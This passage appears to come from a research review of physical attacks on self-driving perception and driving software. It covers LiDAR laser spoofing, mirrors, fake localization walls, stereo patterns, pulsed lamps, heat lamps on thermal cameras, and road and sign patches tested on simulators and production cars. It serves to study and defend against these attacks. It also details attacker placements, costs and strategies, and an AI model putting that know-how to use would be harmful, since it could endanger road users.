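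The 96% figure does not apply to LiDARs that the researchers identified as having fingerprinting. Against one of these, the Hesai AT128, the adaptive attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h, but 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal. That rate is hard to interpret, because even without an attack the detector found the pedestrian in 49% of measurements at that range.

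The researchers also tested a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at a deliberately low 5 km/h. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall. The vehicle's LiDAR was an older model with a fixed scan pattern. The experiments show that an attacker can track a LiDAR at road speed and that removing points can cause a collision, but no single run combined road speed, a recent LiDAR and automatic driving.

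Besides stronger randomization, the researchers recommend software that recognizes the scattered points left by flooding and slows the car down.

### Mirrors

An attacker can also redirect the LiDAR's own pulses. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, did this with flat mirrors that cost about $60. If a mirror sends the beam towards the sky, no echo returns, and whatever stands behind the mirror disappears from the scan. If the beam hits another object and returns by way of the mirror, a ghost object appears behind the mirror, because the LiDAR calculates positions as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. For example, if the mirror is 8 metres from the LiDAR and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the ghost appears 12 metres from the LiDAR.

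Fingerprinting should not help here, because the pulses are genuine. In outdoor tests with a vehicle running Autoware, the false points led to wrong detections and emergency braking. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal cameras, light fingerprinting and comparison with other sensors as defences, all of which have practical limits.

### Misleading a vehicle about its own position

Many vehicles also use LiDAR for localization. In scan matching, software shifts and turns the newest scan until it lines up with earlier ones, and the shift shows how far the vehicle has moved. Earlier attackers injected a curved wall at a fixed distance. That worked in open places, but among buildings the scan contained enough real points to keep the estimate correct.

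In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false points in the shape of a flat wall or a corner, so that the points all pulled the position estimate in a consistent direction. They also kept changing the shape's distance, so that each scan disagreed with the one before. Matching software ignores points that jump too far between scans, which limits how fast the wall can move. In their simulations, the wall moved 49 metres in 5 seconds, or about 1 metre per scan at ten scans a second.

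In a real-world demonstration in an area with many structures, the new attack disrupted the position estimate, while the older ones had no effect. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, could take a car out of its lane.

Their defence compares the vehicle's direction and speed as estimated from LiDAR with estimates from its motion sensors, which a laser cannot alter. If the weighted sum of the differences in direction and speed exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the LiDAR estimate and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. The defence detected errors caused by spoofing with over 90% accuracy. But motion-sensor errors build up over time, so it suits short attacks better than long ones.

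### Electromagnetic interference and sound

Radio waves can induce unwanted currents in a sensor's electronics. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that used such interference against LiDARs, cameras and thermal cameras. In thermal cameras, it caused errors in the sensor's output data or interrupted the output. Unlike in laser spoofing, the attacker disturbs the circuits and does not have to imitate an echo. The paper also cites an attack that blurred a camera's picture by using sound to make its image stabilizer correct for nonexistent movement.

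### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates depth from two images taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its shift, which is larger for nearer objects. Suppose a camera's depth estimate in metres is 84 divided by the shift in pixels, so a shift of 12 pixels means 7 metres. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match as well as the correct one, giving depths of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

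Researchers had already misled stereo cameras in *DoubleStar* (2021) by shining two beams of light at them. The software matched one light in the left image with the other light in the right, so it detected an object much closer than the projectors, which were 9 metres away.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used only simple repeating patterns to distort depth estimates. They tested the attack on two conventional matching algorithms, three learned models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and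 robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear too close.

A repeated pattern alone does not always distort depth estimates. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plain repeated pattern was placed 7 metres away, and its estimated distance was 7.1 metres. *Illusion of Depth* attributes the weakness to how cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so how well the pattern matches the camera may explain why repetition works in some cases and not in others.

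As a defence, the team used similarity scores to detect ambiguous matches and suppress the wrong depths. For learned models, they changed the model itself. The stripes of an ordinary fence can confuse the same software even without an attacker.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This technique, called high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the lighting stays the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a pulsing lamp. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one, so the exposures no longer match, and merging them can darken the picture even though the lamp adds light.

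The eight camera platforms tested reacted very differently. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched brightness. On a Wyze security camera, half were at least 33.7% darker. The Wyze also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials, but in none of the trials with steady or randomly timed light. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead. One camera running without HDR also produced darker pictures, though rarely as dark, so HDR's merging of exposures does not explain every effect.

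The test of the driver-assistance system OpenPilot used a comma 3X, a device that runs it, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres in front. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display stopped showing a path, but the researchers did not observe its internal detections or test a moving car. The attack also depends on darkness, since in simulated daylight it changed brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest settings.

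The proposed defence checks each exposure and leaves out one that looks inconsistent. In simulated night scenes, it caught all 756 corrupted exposures without rejecting any clean ones, and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The test favoured the defence because only the long exposure was corrupted. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, while a camera running at 30 frames per second captures a new image every 33 milliseconds.

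### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras help some driverless vehicles detect people at night or in fog. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found three weaknesses in these cameras using a $20 ceramic heat lamp that gives off no visible light.

The first comes from contrast adjustment. A thermal camera has to compress thousands of temperature levels into 256 shades of grey. Its software normally does this unevenly to preserve detail, but in scenes with widely varying temperatures it can fall back on a simple linear rule:

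output = α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here, I is a pixel's raw value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image, and α is a constant for the camera. If the values run from 6,800 to 7,600, a pedestrian at 7,200 is halfway up the scale. If a lamp anywhere in the image raises the maximum to 14,800, the same pedestrian is only 5% of the way up and almost disappears.

The researchers drove a car at 40 km/h from 50 metres away towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. With images from a FLIR Boson camera, three detectors missed the pedestrian every time. They missed the pedestrian 93% to 100% of the time with a second camera and 43% to 78% with a third. For the Boson, though, the team had chosen a setting that had triggered the linear rule in earlier outdoor tests. At typical settings, 19% to 32% of scenes in one driving dataset would trigger the rule.

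Every few minutes, the camera recalibrates by averaging recent images to estimate its own sensor error, which it subtracts from later images. If a hot, human-shaped source is in view during this process, the camera includes its heat in the error estimate. This leaves a cold silhouette in the image after the source has gone, until the next recalibration. At 40 km/h, detectors identified the silhouette as a pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras.

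Heat can also reflect inside the lens and form a ghost on the opposite side of the image. The ghost keeps the shape of its source, unlike most lens flare in ordinary cameras. It fooled detectors reliably when the camera was still, but it fooled them in only 24% to 76% of images taken from a robot moving at 2.5 km/h.

The team wrote a correction for each weakness. One ignores sudden spikes of heat when adjusting contrast. It raised detection to between 96% and 100% in a test with a stationary pedestrian. Another stops updating the calibration of any pixel whose estimated error has risen for too long, and a third dims the spot where a very hot object's reflection would appear. These corrections worked against the attacks the team designed them for. An adaptive attacker might do better, for example by varying the heat so that the estimated error never rises long enough to stop the updates.

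### Errors that arise before the model runs

The pulsed-light and thermal attacks change the picture inside the camera, before any learned model receives it. The stereo attack also works on conventional matching algorithms that contain no learned model. Sara Rampazzi, who led the thermal research, told heise online's *Study* that "the data are pretty much already manipulated" by the time the car or drone uses them.

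Hardening the model is therefore only a partial defense. As the lamp grew hotter, one detector in the thermal study lost accuracy more gradually than the others, perhaps because its training had included images with altered contrast. But no training can recover detail that the camera has discarded, and a detector that correctly recognizes human silhouettes will still report a pedestrian when the silhouette is fake. More direct repairs would be made in the sensor's software, which usually only the manufacturer can access. Rampazzi's team alerted some thermal camera makers but does not expect to learn whether they changed anything.

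### What an attacker would need

The experiments placed very different demands on the attacker.

| Attack | Position in the main tests | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser that hides an object | Roadside, up to 110 m from the car | A straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height |
| Laser that shifts the car's estimated position | Beside the route | Knowledge of the route and the LiDAR model |
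| Mirror | In the LiDAR's line of sight | The right angle and, for a ghost, an object for the beam to hit |
| Repeating pattern | On the obstacle itself | A vehicle that relies on stereo depth |
| Pulsed light | 2 to 3 m in front of the camera | Dim surroundings |
| Heat that hides a pedestrian | Up to 50 m away | A camera that falls back on the linear rule |
| Heat that leaves a false pedestrian | 0.5 to 3 m from the camera | 5 to 83 seconds of exposure around a recalibration |
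| Heat reflected in the lens | 1 to 2 m from the camera | Steady alignment |

The laser system had the longest range and cost the most. Its parts came to $2,300, and the researchers also used $11,400 worth of laboratory equipment, much of which they think cheaper devices could replace. A heat lamp costs far less, but to leave a false pedestrian in the image, an attacker would have to hold it close to the camera for some time, for instance from the vehicle ahead at a red light.

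## Closed-loop tests of whole driving systems

Whether a false detection makes the car move wrongly depends on the software between the detector and the wheels, and on what the sensors pick up as the car gets closer. In closed-loop tests, researchers run that software in a simulator or a vehicle.

### Hidden stop signs that cars still obeyed

Researchers who hid stop signs from detectors usually counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a car would drive past the sign without stopping. The team printed full-size signs from earlier studies and filmed them from the road at distances between 45 and 4 metres to measure the detection rate on each stretch of road. In the driving simulator SVL, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output often enough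 to match the measured rates. The rest of the simulated driving system consisted of a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and conventional controllers.

The most successful attack hid the stop sign from the detector 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five attack-detector pairs made the car cross the stop line in settings where it stopped for an ordinary sign.

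The main reason is the tracker, which starts following an object only after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a run of consecutive misses. Apollo's tracker drops an object after 6 misses, and one research tracker does so after 40. If an attack hides a sign in 71% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.71⁶, or about 13%. For 40 misses, it is about one in a million.

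The attacks also worked best at distances that matter less for stopping. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, but between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found its altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The 71.2% average is misleading because it counts every miss beyond 20 metres as a success for the attack, although the detector in that test, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign at that range. Between 10 and 15 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

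Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how the car moves and brakes. A sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a sign spends four times as many frames near 40 pixels as near 80. Earlier attackers had optimized their patterns for all sizes equally. The redesigned attacks used this distribution and concentrated on distances at which the car could still stop. They raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% on average. Against YOLO v5, they caused violations in every run at 35 mph, but in only 10% of runs at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment.

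The older attacks also caused failures in some configurations. In one test at 35 mph with Autoware.AI's tracker settings, an original attack caused violations in half the runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². The stopping distance, v²/2a, is 36 metres at the lower braking rate and 20 metres at the higher one. The car that braked more gently therefore had to react farther from the sign, where the attack hid it in almost every frame. An older adversarial T-shirt also led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs. The paper's claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effects therefore applies only to the stop signs and settings in its first experiment.

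### How errors fade or grow between modules

A tracker that compensates for brief missed detections can also make a car keep tracking a false object. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) notes that trackers may reject inconsistent detections, but that attacks can also break up real tracks and create false ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe such effects with a "system error propagation graph". Each node is a physical attack, an error inside the system or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. The nodes have ratings for properties such as the error's precision, continuity and distance from the vehicle.

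A few rules determine how the ratings change along the way:

- If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is at most medium. Tracking can raise that to high by filling the gaps.
- Sensor fusion passes on a false detection only if the attacked sensor dominates the combined result.
- Prediction can turn an error at medium distance into an expected conflict close to the car, but only if the error is continuous and changes over time.
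- Hard braking or a collision requires an error close to the car.

In the survey's example, an attacker uses laser pulses to create a ghost vehicle. A static ghost has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and spoofing an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult. A moving ghost can have the same effect from farther away. If it appears 25 metres ahead in the next lane and shifts 20 centimetres sideways with each scan, at ten scans a second, the tracker estimates its sideways speed at 2 metres per second. The prediction module then forecasts that it will enter the car's lane in less than two seconds, and the planner may brake hard to avoid a collision.

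Zhang and colleagues derived this case from the graph and did not run a driving test of it, but they tested three related ideas on recorded driving data. In one, they switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker deleted the original track, and the prediction module had too little history to forecast the vehicle's path. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made another vehicle appear likely to accelerate towards it.

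Complete driving systems can also stop errors that simplified research versions let through. In an earlier attack, objects placed around a parked car made a prediction model predict that the car would move. Apollo does not make predictions for stationary objects, so the attack would fail. It also uses its neural predictor only when an object is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Other errors matter only in particular situations; for example, a misread speed-limit sign may have no effect in slow traffic.

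The graph organizes expert judgment and does not calculate probabilities. Two specialists independently built each graph and then settled their differences. Fifteen other researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% of these reviewers rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty.

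### A dirty road that steers the car

Lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, was easier to disrupt than stopping at signs. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a grey pattern that looks like dirt on a road repair. It made OpenPilot's lane detector report lane lines that bend to one side.

OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so at 45 mph one bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to keep working as the car drifts and the camera's view of it changes. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict each later image and optimized the pattern for the whole sequence. A 12-metre pattern made this way succeeded in 66% of cases, while one of the same length optimized for a single frame with random shifts never succeeded.

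For their main test, the researchers created 80 scenarios from 40 recorded drives and calculated the path the car would take. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react. With patterns 24 to 36 metres long, 97.5% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. In a simulator, the car started from 18 different positions and hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

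Sato, Shen and colleagues also tested the attack on a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. In the attack runs, the researchers fed lane-detection errors from the simulator into the car's software instead of putting a pattern on the road. They tested the printed pattern separately, on a paper road at 1:12 scale with OpenPilot's own camera. It produced a steering angle of 24.5°, close to the 23.4° they had calculated. The experiments together cover every step from the printed pattern to the collision, but no single run tested the whole sequence.

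The Camry's other safety functions did not prevent the collisions. Lane departure warning gave no alert because it relied on the same misled lane detector. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and emergency braking did not activate.

The contrast with stop signs comes partly from how the car uses each detection. A few correct frames are enough for a tracker to store a sign and for the car to stop. Lane centring steers continuously, so small errors in the same direction add up.

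### Choosing an attack for each state

The dirty-road attack has one target, the lane detector. An attacker who can interfere with several models has to decide which to attack and when, and the Markov decision process of Choi and colleagues gives a way to calculate the answer. Let T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) be the probability that the car moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the attacker tries to force action *a*, allowing for failed attempts. Reaching the target state is worth 1 to the attacker, and each step of delay multiplies that by a discount factor γ below 1. The value of any other state is then

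V(*s*) = max over *a* of γ · Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · V(*s′*)

In a made-up example, the car is cruising (C), slowing (D) or stopped, and the attacker wants it stopped. While the car cruises, the attacker can try to force an emergency stop, which works 30% of the time, or a slowdown, which works 80% of the time. While it slows, the attacker can try to force a full stop, which works with probability β. After any failed attempt, the car is cruising again. Let γ be 0.9.

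If the attacker always tries for an emergency stop, then

V(C) = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 · V(C)), so V(C) = 0.27 / 0.37 ≈ 0.73

If the attacker slows the car first, two equations apply:

V(C) = 0.9 × (0.8 · V(D) + 0.2 · V(C)), so V(C) ≈ 0.878 · V(D)

V(D) = 0.9 × (β + (1 − β) · V(C))

With β = 0.9, the second equation becomes V(D) = 0.81 + 0.09 · V(C), and V(C) ≈ 0.77. Slowing the car first is therefore the better attack. With β = 0.5, the same calculation gives V(C) ≈ 0.65, so the attacker should try to trigger the emergency stop. The better attack changes when β is about 0.72.

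The two cases differ only in the weakness of the models the car uses while slowing, yet this changes the best attack on the cruising car. Defenders also gain little by cutting β from 0.9 to 0.5. The attacker's value falls only from 0.77 to 0.73, because the attacker can switch to the emergency stop.

Choi and colleagues describe a similar choice between making a car decelerate and making it park. They write that the attacker prefers the route whose last step has the smaller success probability, but their formula implies the opposite. They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine but has limited knowledge of the models. If the attacker has a fixed deadline, the best action also depends on how much time is left. They have not yet worked out a defence, but they suggest that engineers might redesign the state machine. The method is harder to apply to an end-to-end driving model,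 which has no explicit list of states.

### Tests of end-to-end driving models

End-to-end models turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands, without separate modules for tracking and prediction. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on four such planners and reported a 100% attack success rate against all four on one recorded drive. But the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3% for the two planners with the largest increases, and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may amount to just two extra collisions.

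A random texture also scored 100% against one planner without changing its collision rate, so that measure of success is a poor indicator of safety. Results averaged over many drives are more informative. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the rate of dangerously short times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives, so they do not show what the planner would do over a long closed-loop run.

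Other researchers have moved to closed-loop tests. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which another car displays images on a screen to lead the victim car along a route the attacker chooses. The attacker has to influence the victim through many cycles of sensing and steering. The tests used a driving simulator and a small model car.

Closed-loop studies often use the CARLA simulator's scoring system. *AD²* (2026), which tests three attacks on two end-to-end models, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 33.6.

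A similar score in Li, Wang and colleagues' *Safety2Drive* (2025) shows how such numbers can be misleading. Safety2Drive is a library of 70 driving tests based on regulations and standards, with tools for adding bad weather or attacks. Li and colleagues ran four driving models on eight of the tests. LMDrive, which uses a language model, had the highest average score and no violations. But it completed only 2% of the route when a pedestrian suddenly crossed or another car cut in, and a car that barely moves breaks few rules, though it may block traffic. The paper also gives LMDrive's average score as 63.8, but the individual results it reports average 68.3.

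They ran these closed-loop tests without attacks and report the effects of attacks only for perception models. A patch lowered the average precision of a car detector from 0.895 to 0.723 across the eight tests. Precision fell from 0.839 to 0.381 when the car met oncoming traffic, but did not change in a right turn. A camouflage pattern had nearly the opposite effect in those two tests. The result of an attack study that uses a single scene could therefore depend heavily on which scene it uses.

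### Attacks on a small physical car

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on a small robot car driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The car steered towards a point that a neural network selected from images of the road. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack in each run. The table gives the average steering deviation on the software's own scale.

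| Attack | Steering deviation | Frame rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering the model's output | 0.72 | 0.3% change |
| Projected gradient descent on the camera image | 0.42 | 68.5% drop |
| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | 4.0% change |
| Dropping camera frames | below 0.1 | 74.8% drop |

Nguyen and colleagues propose using such differences to identify an attack while it happens. For example, a sudden drop in frame rate with little change in steering would suggest an attack on timing.

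Only the projected lane lines were a physical attack, so they are the most useful result for judging a roadside attacker. They did change the steering, but the car had one camera, no other sensors to compare it with and no defences. For the other attacks, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The car's own computer also calculated the gradient attack, which explains the drop in frame rate. That attack could change brightness by up to about 57 on a 255-point scale, compared with the usual 8. Its ten small steps could cover only a tenth of that range from a random starting point, so most of the change was probably noise.

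### Simulators, open software and chosen scenes

Some studies run attacks in a simulator without closing the loop. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) places patches on simulated trucks but only passes the resulting images to a detector. Others include the car's response but not an attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) feeds two controllers perception errors of different lengths and sizes. This can show which errors are dangerous, but not whether an attacker could cause them.

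Wang and colleagues' simulation used real measurements but deleted detections at random, frame by frame. This simplification may have favoured the car. On a real road, consecutive images are nearly identical, so misses probably come in clusters, and a long cluster makes a tracker drop a sign. Wang and colleagues also filmed only on sunny days.

Many of these studies used about ten runs per condition. With ten runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and 100% with a true rate as low as 74%. The driving models can also perform poorly without any attack, which makes it harder to tell how many failures an attack has caused. Three of the four in Safety2Drive scored 49 to 54 out of 100 when not under attack.

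Researchers rely on Apollo, Autoware and OpenPilot because they can inspect and run the code. The results depend on details such as tracker settings and braking strength, which may differ in commercial systems. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform meant to narrow this gap by linking CARLA to physical vehicles, including five commercial models. It offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, and can record a driver's eye movements, brain activity and decisions to take over. The paper contains no attack results, so it remains unclear how closely the platform's simulations match the behaviour of the commercial cars.

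## Measurements on production vehicles

Researchers can borrow or rent a production car, stage an attack in front of it, and record what the dashboard shows or how the car moves.

### Tesla and Mobileye, 2019 and 2020

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road led Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to steer a car into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot and should always be ready to. The lab had also broken into Autopilot's software and steered a car with a gamepad. Tesla treated that as a vulnerability, which it said it had already fixed with security updates.

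In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported an attack on a camera system from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver-assistance technology. The researchers started with four stickers designed using their own sign classifier. They removed stickers one by one and found that five centimetres of black tape was enough to make two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked. The cars seemed to speed up only with an early version of the cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped its lever.

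Other researchers used projected or displayed images. In Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a speed-limit sign onto a building, and a Mobileye 630 PRO changed the limit it displayed to the driver from 30 to 90 km/h. The device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X stop in the road by inserting a stop sign into a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. The car also braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road.

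Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica that the projected sign revealed no flaw, because the system had detected an image of a sign and accepted it. They expected other inputs, such as GPS, to limit the harm in more automated cars. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reported that Tesla declined to comment on an early version of the phantom research because the researchers had enabled an experimental stop-sign function, whose code Tesla later removed. The researchers replied that this function was not involved in the sudden braking or in a test where projected lane lines drew the car towards oncoming traffic.

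Some of these results soon went out of date. McAfee could not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though it did little testing. It also noted that new Teslas did not seem to read signs. By 2023, Tesla was again among the brands with sign recognition. But older cars stay on the road. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable hardware and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of various brands might contain the same Mobileye chip. Nobody had tested whether the tape worked on the other brands, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix the older systems.

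### Thirty tests on four cars

Most of these demonstrations involved one or two products, so they could not show how common the weaknesses were. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They list five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, they do not reveal which one they left out or which result belongs to which car.

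The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. RP2 is the detector version of the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB is the attack that Ma and colleagues later compared with DiffSign, and FTE dates from 2022. None of the original researchers had published their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On the original research models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

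The researchers developed each attack separately on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign. They drove towards each altered sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs, three could recognize speed limits, and one could do both. Testing six patterns against each of these five functions gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each combination three times.

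The car displayed the correct sign in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it in every run for the other two. Both failures involved car C2 and stop signs, one with the RP2 pattern made on Faster R-CNN and the other with the SIB pattern made on YOLO v5. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

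The earlier transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but fooled C2. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its inventors' own tests, but it failed against all four cars here. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's maker may have tuned stop-sign recognition to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model, but they could not check either explanation.

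Three runs per test give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If all three fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 63%, and if all three succeed, it could be as low as 37%. The researchers argue that more runs would probably not have changed such uniform results, and estimate that 30 runs per test would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the daylight would have changed.

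The team measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car would have braked. It estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, it counted every car sold by all five brands, including one it did not test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in all its models. UC Irvine (2025) announced that such attacks can hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others, but on the production cars the study tested only hiding attacks.

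### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute. In two of them, and in C2's speed-limit test, the new limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. C2 also kept its stop-sign symbol on until it had passed that spot. The researchers call this spatial memorization, because the car clears the sign from memory when it reaches a certain place, not after a certain time. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it.

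Maps are unlikely to explain the result, since no map would show temporary signs on a car park roof. Spatial memory can't explain all 28 combinations in which the attack failed. C1, the car without spatial memory, resisted all six stop-sign patterns, so it must have detected the altered signs well enough without it. The stop-sign function that the attack did fool had spatial memory.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

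Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities multiply. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one detection puts the sign into memory:

P(hiding) = *p*ⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

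P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack is practically certain to succeed, since the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.1²⁰. Even an appearing attack with only a 10% chance of working each time would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The value of *n* depends on the car's speed. If the car can detect the sign over a distance *d*, drives at speed *v*, and needs a time *t* to store the sign, then

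*n* = *d* / (*v* · *t*)

Over 30 metres at 30 mph, 20 chances correspond to a storage time of about 0.11 seconds. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is enough for the three cars with memory to store a sign, but they did not test shorter times, so the true *n* is unknown. The formula also suggests that the 5 mph tests favoured the cars, because an attack had to hide the sign for about 22 seconds over 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph.

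An attack's success rate also varies with distance. The researchers therefore divided the road into *k* equal stretches and measured the rate *f*ᵢ on each one. Each stretch contains *n*/*k* chances, so the formulas become

P(hiding) = product over *i* of *f*ᵢ^(*n*/*k*)

P(appearing) = 1 − product over *i* of (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*n*/*k*)

If a hiding attack always works on one half of the road and never on the other, its average success rate is 50%, but the car always stores the sign, so the attack fails. An appearing attack with the same two rates always succeeds, because the car stores the fake sign.

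### Revised success rates

Wang and colleagues printed the attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and applied the formulas to stop signs. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the estimated success rate against a car with spatial memory. For the transfer results, the researchers averaged over six detectors they had not used to make the attacks.

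| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box version of RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and weakness over one such range can make the whole attack fail. At 35 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 20% if the car is assumed to need a full second to store a sign, and practically zero if it is assumed to need a tenth of a second.

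SIB also has an appearing version, whose per-frame white-box success rate was only about a third of the hiding version's. With memory, its rate rose to 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding, and in the transfer tests it was 64.2%, compared with 12.4%. Memory can also reduce the benefit of improving an attack. Combining separate patterns for near and far raised RP2's appearing rate by about 22% per frame, but only from 98.2% to 100% with memory.

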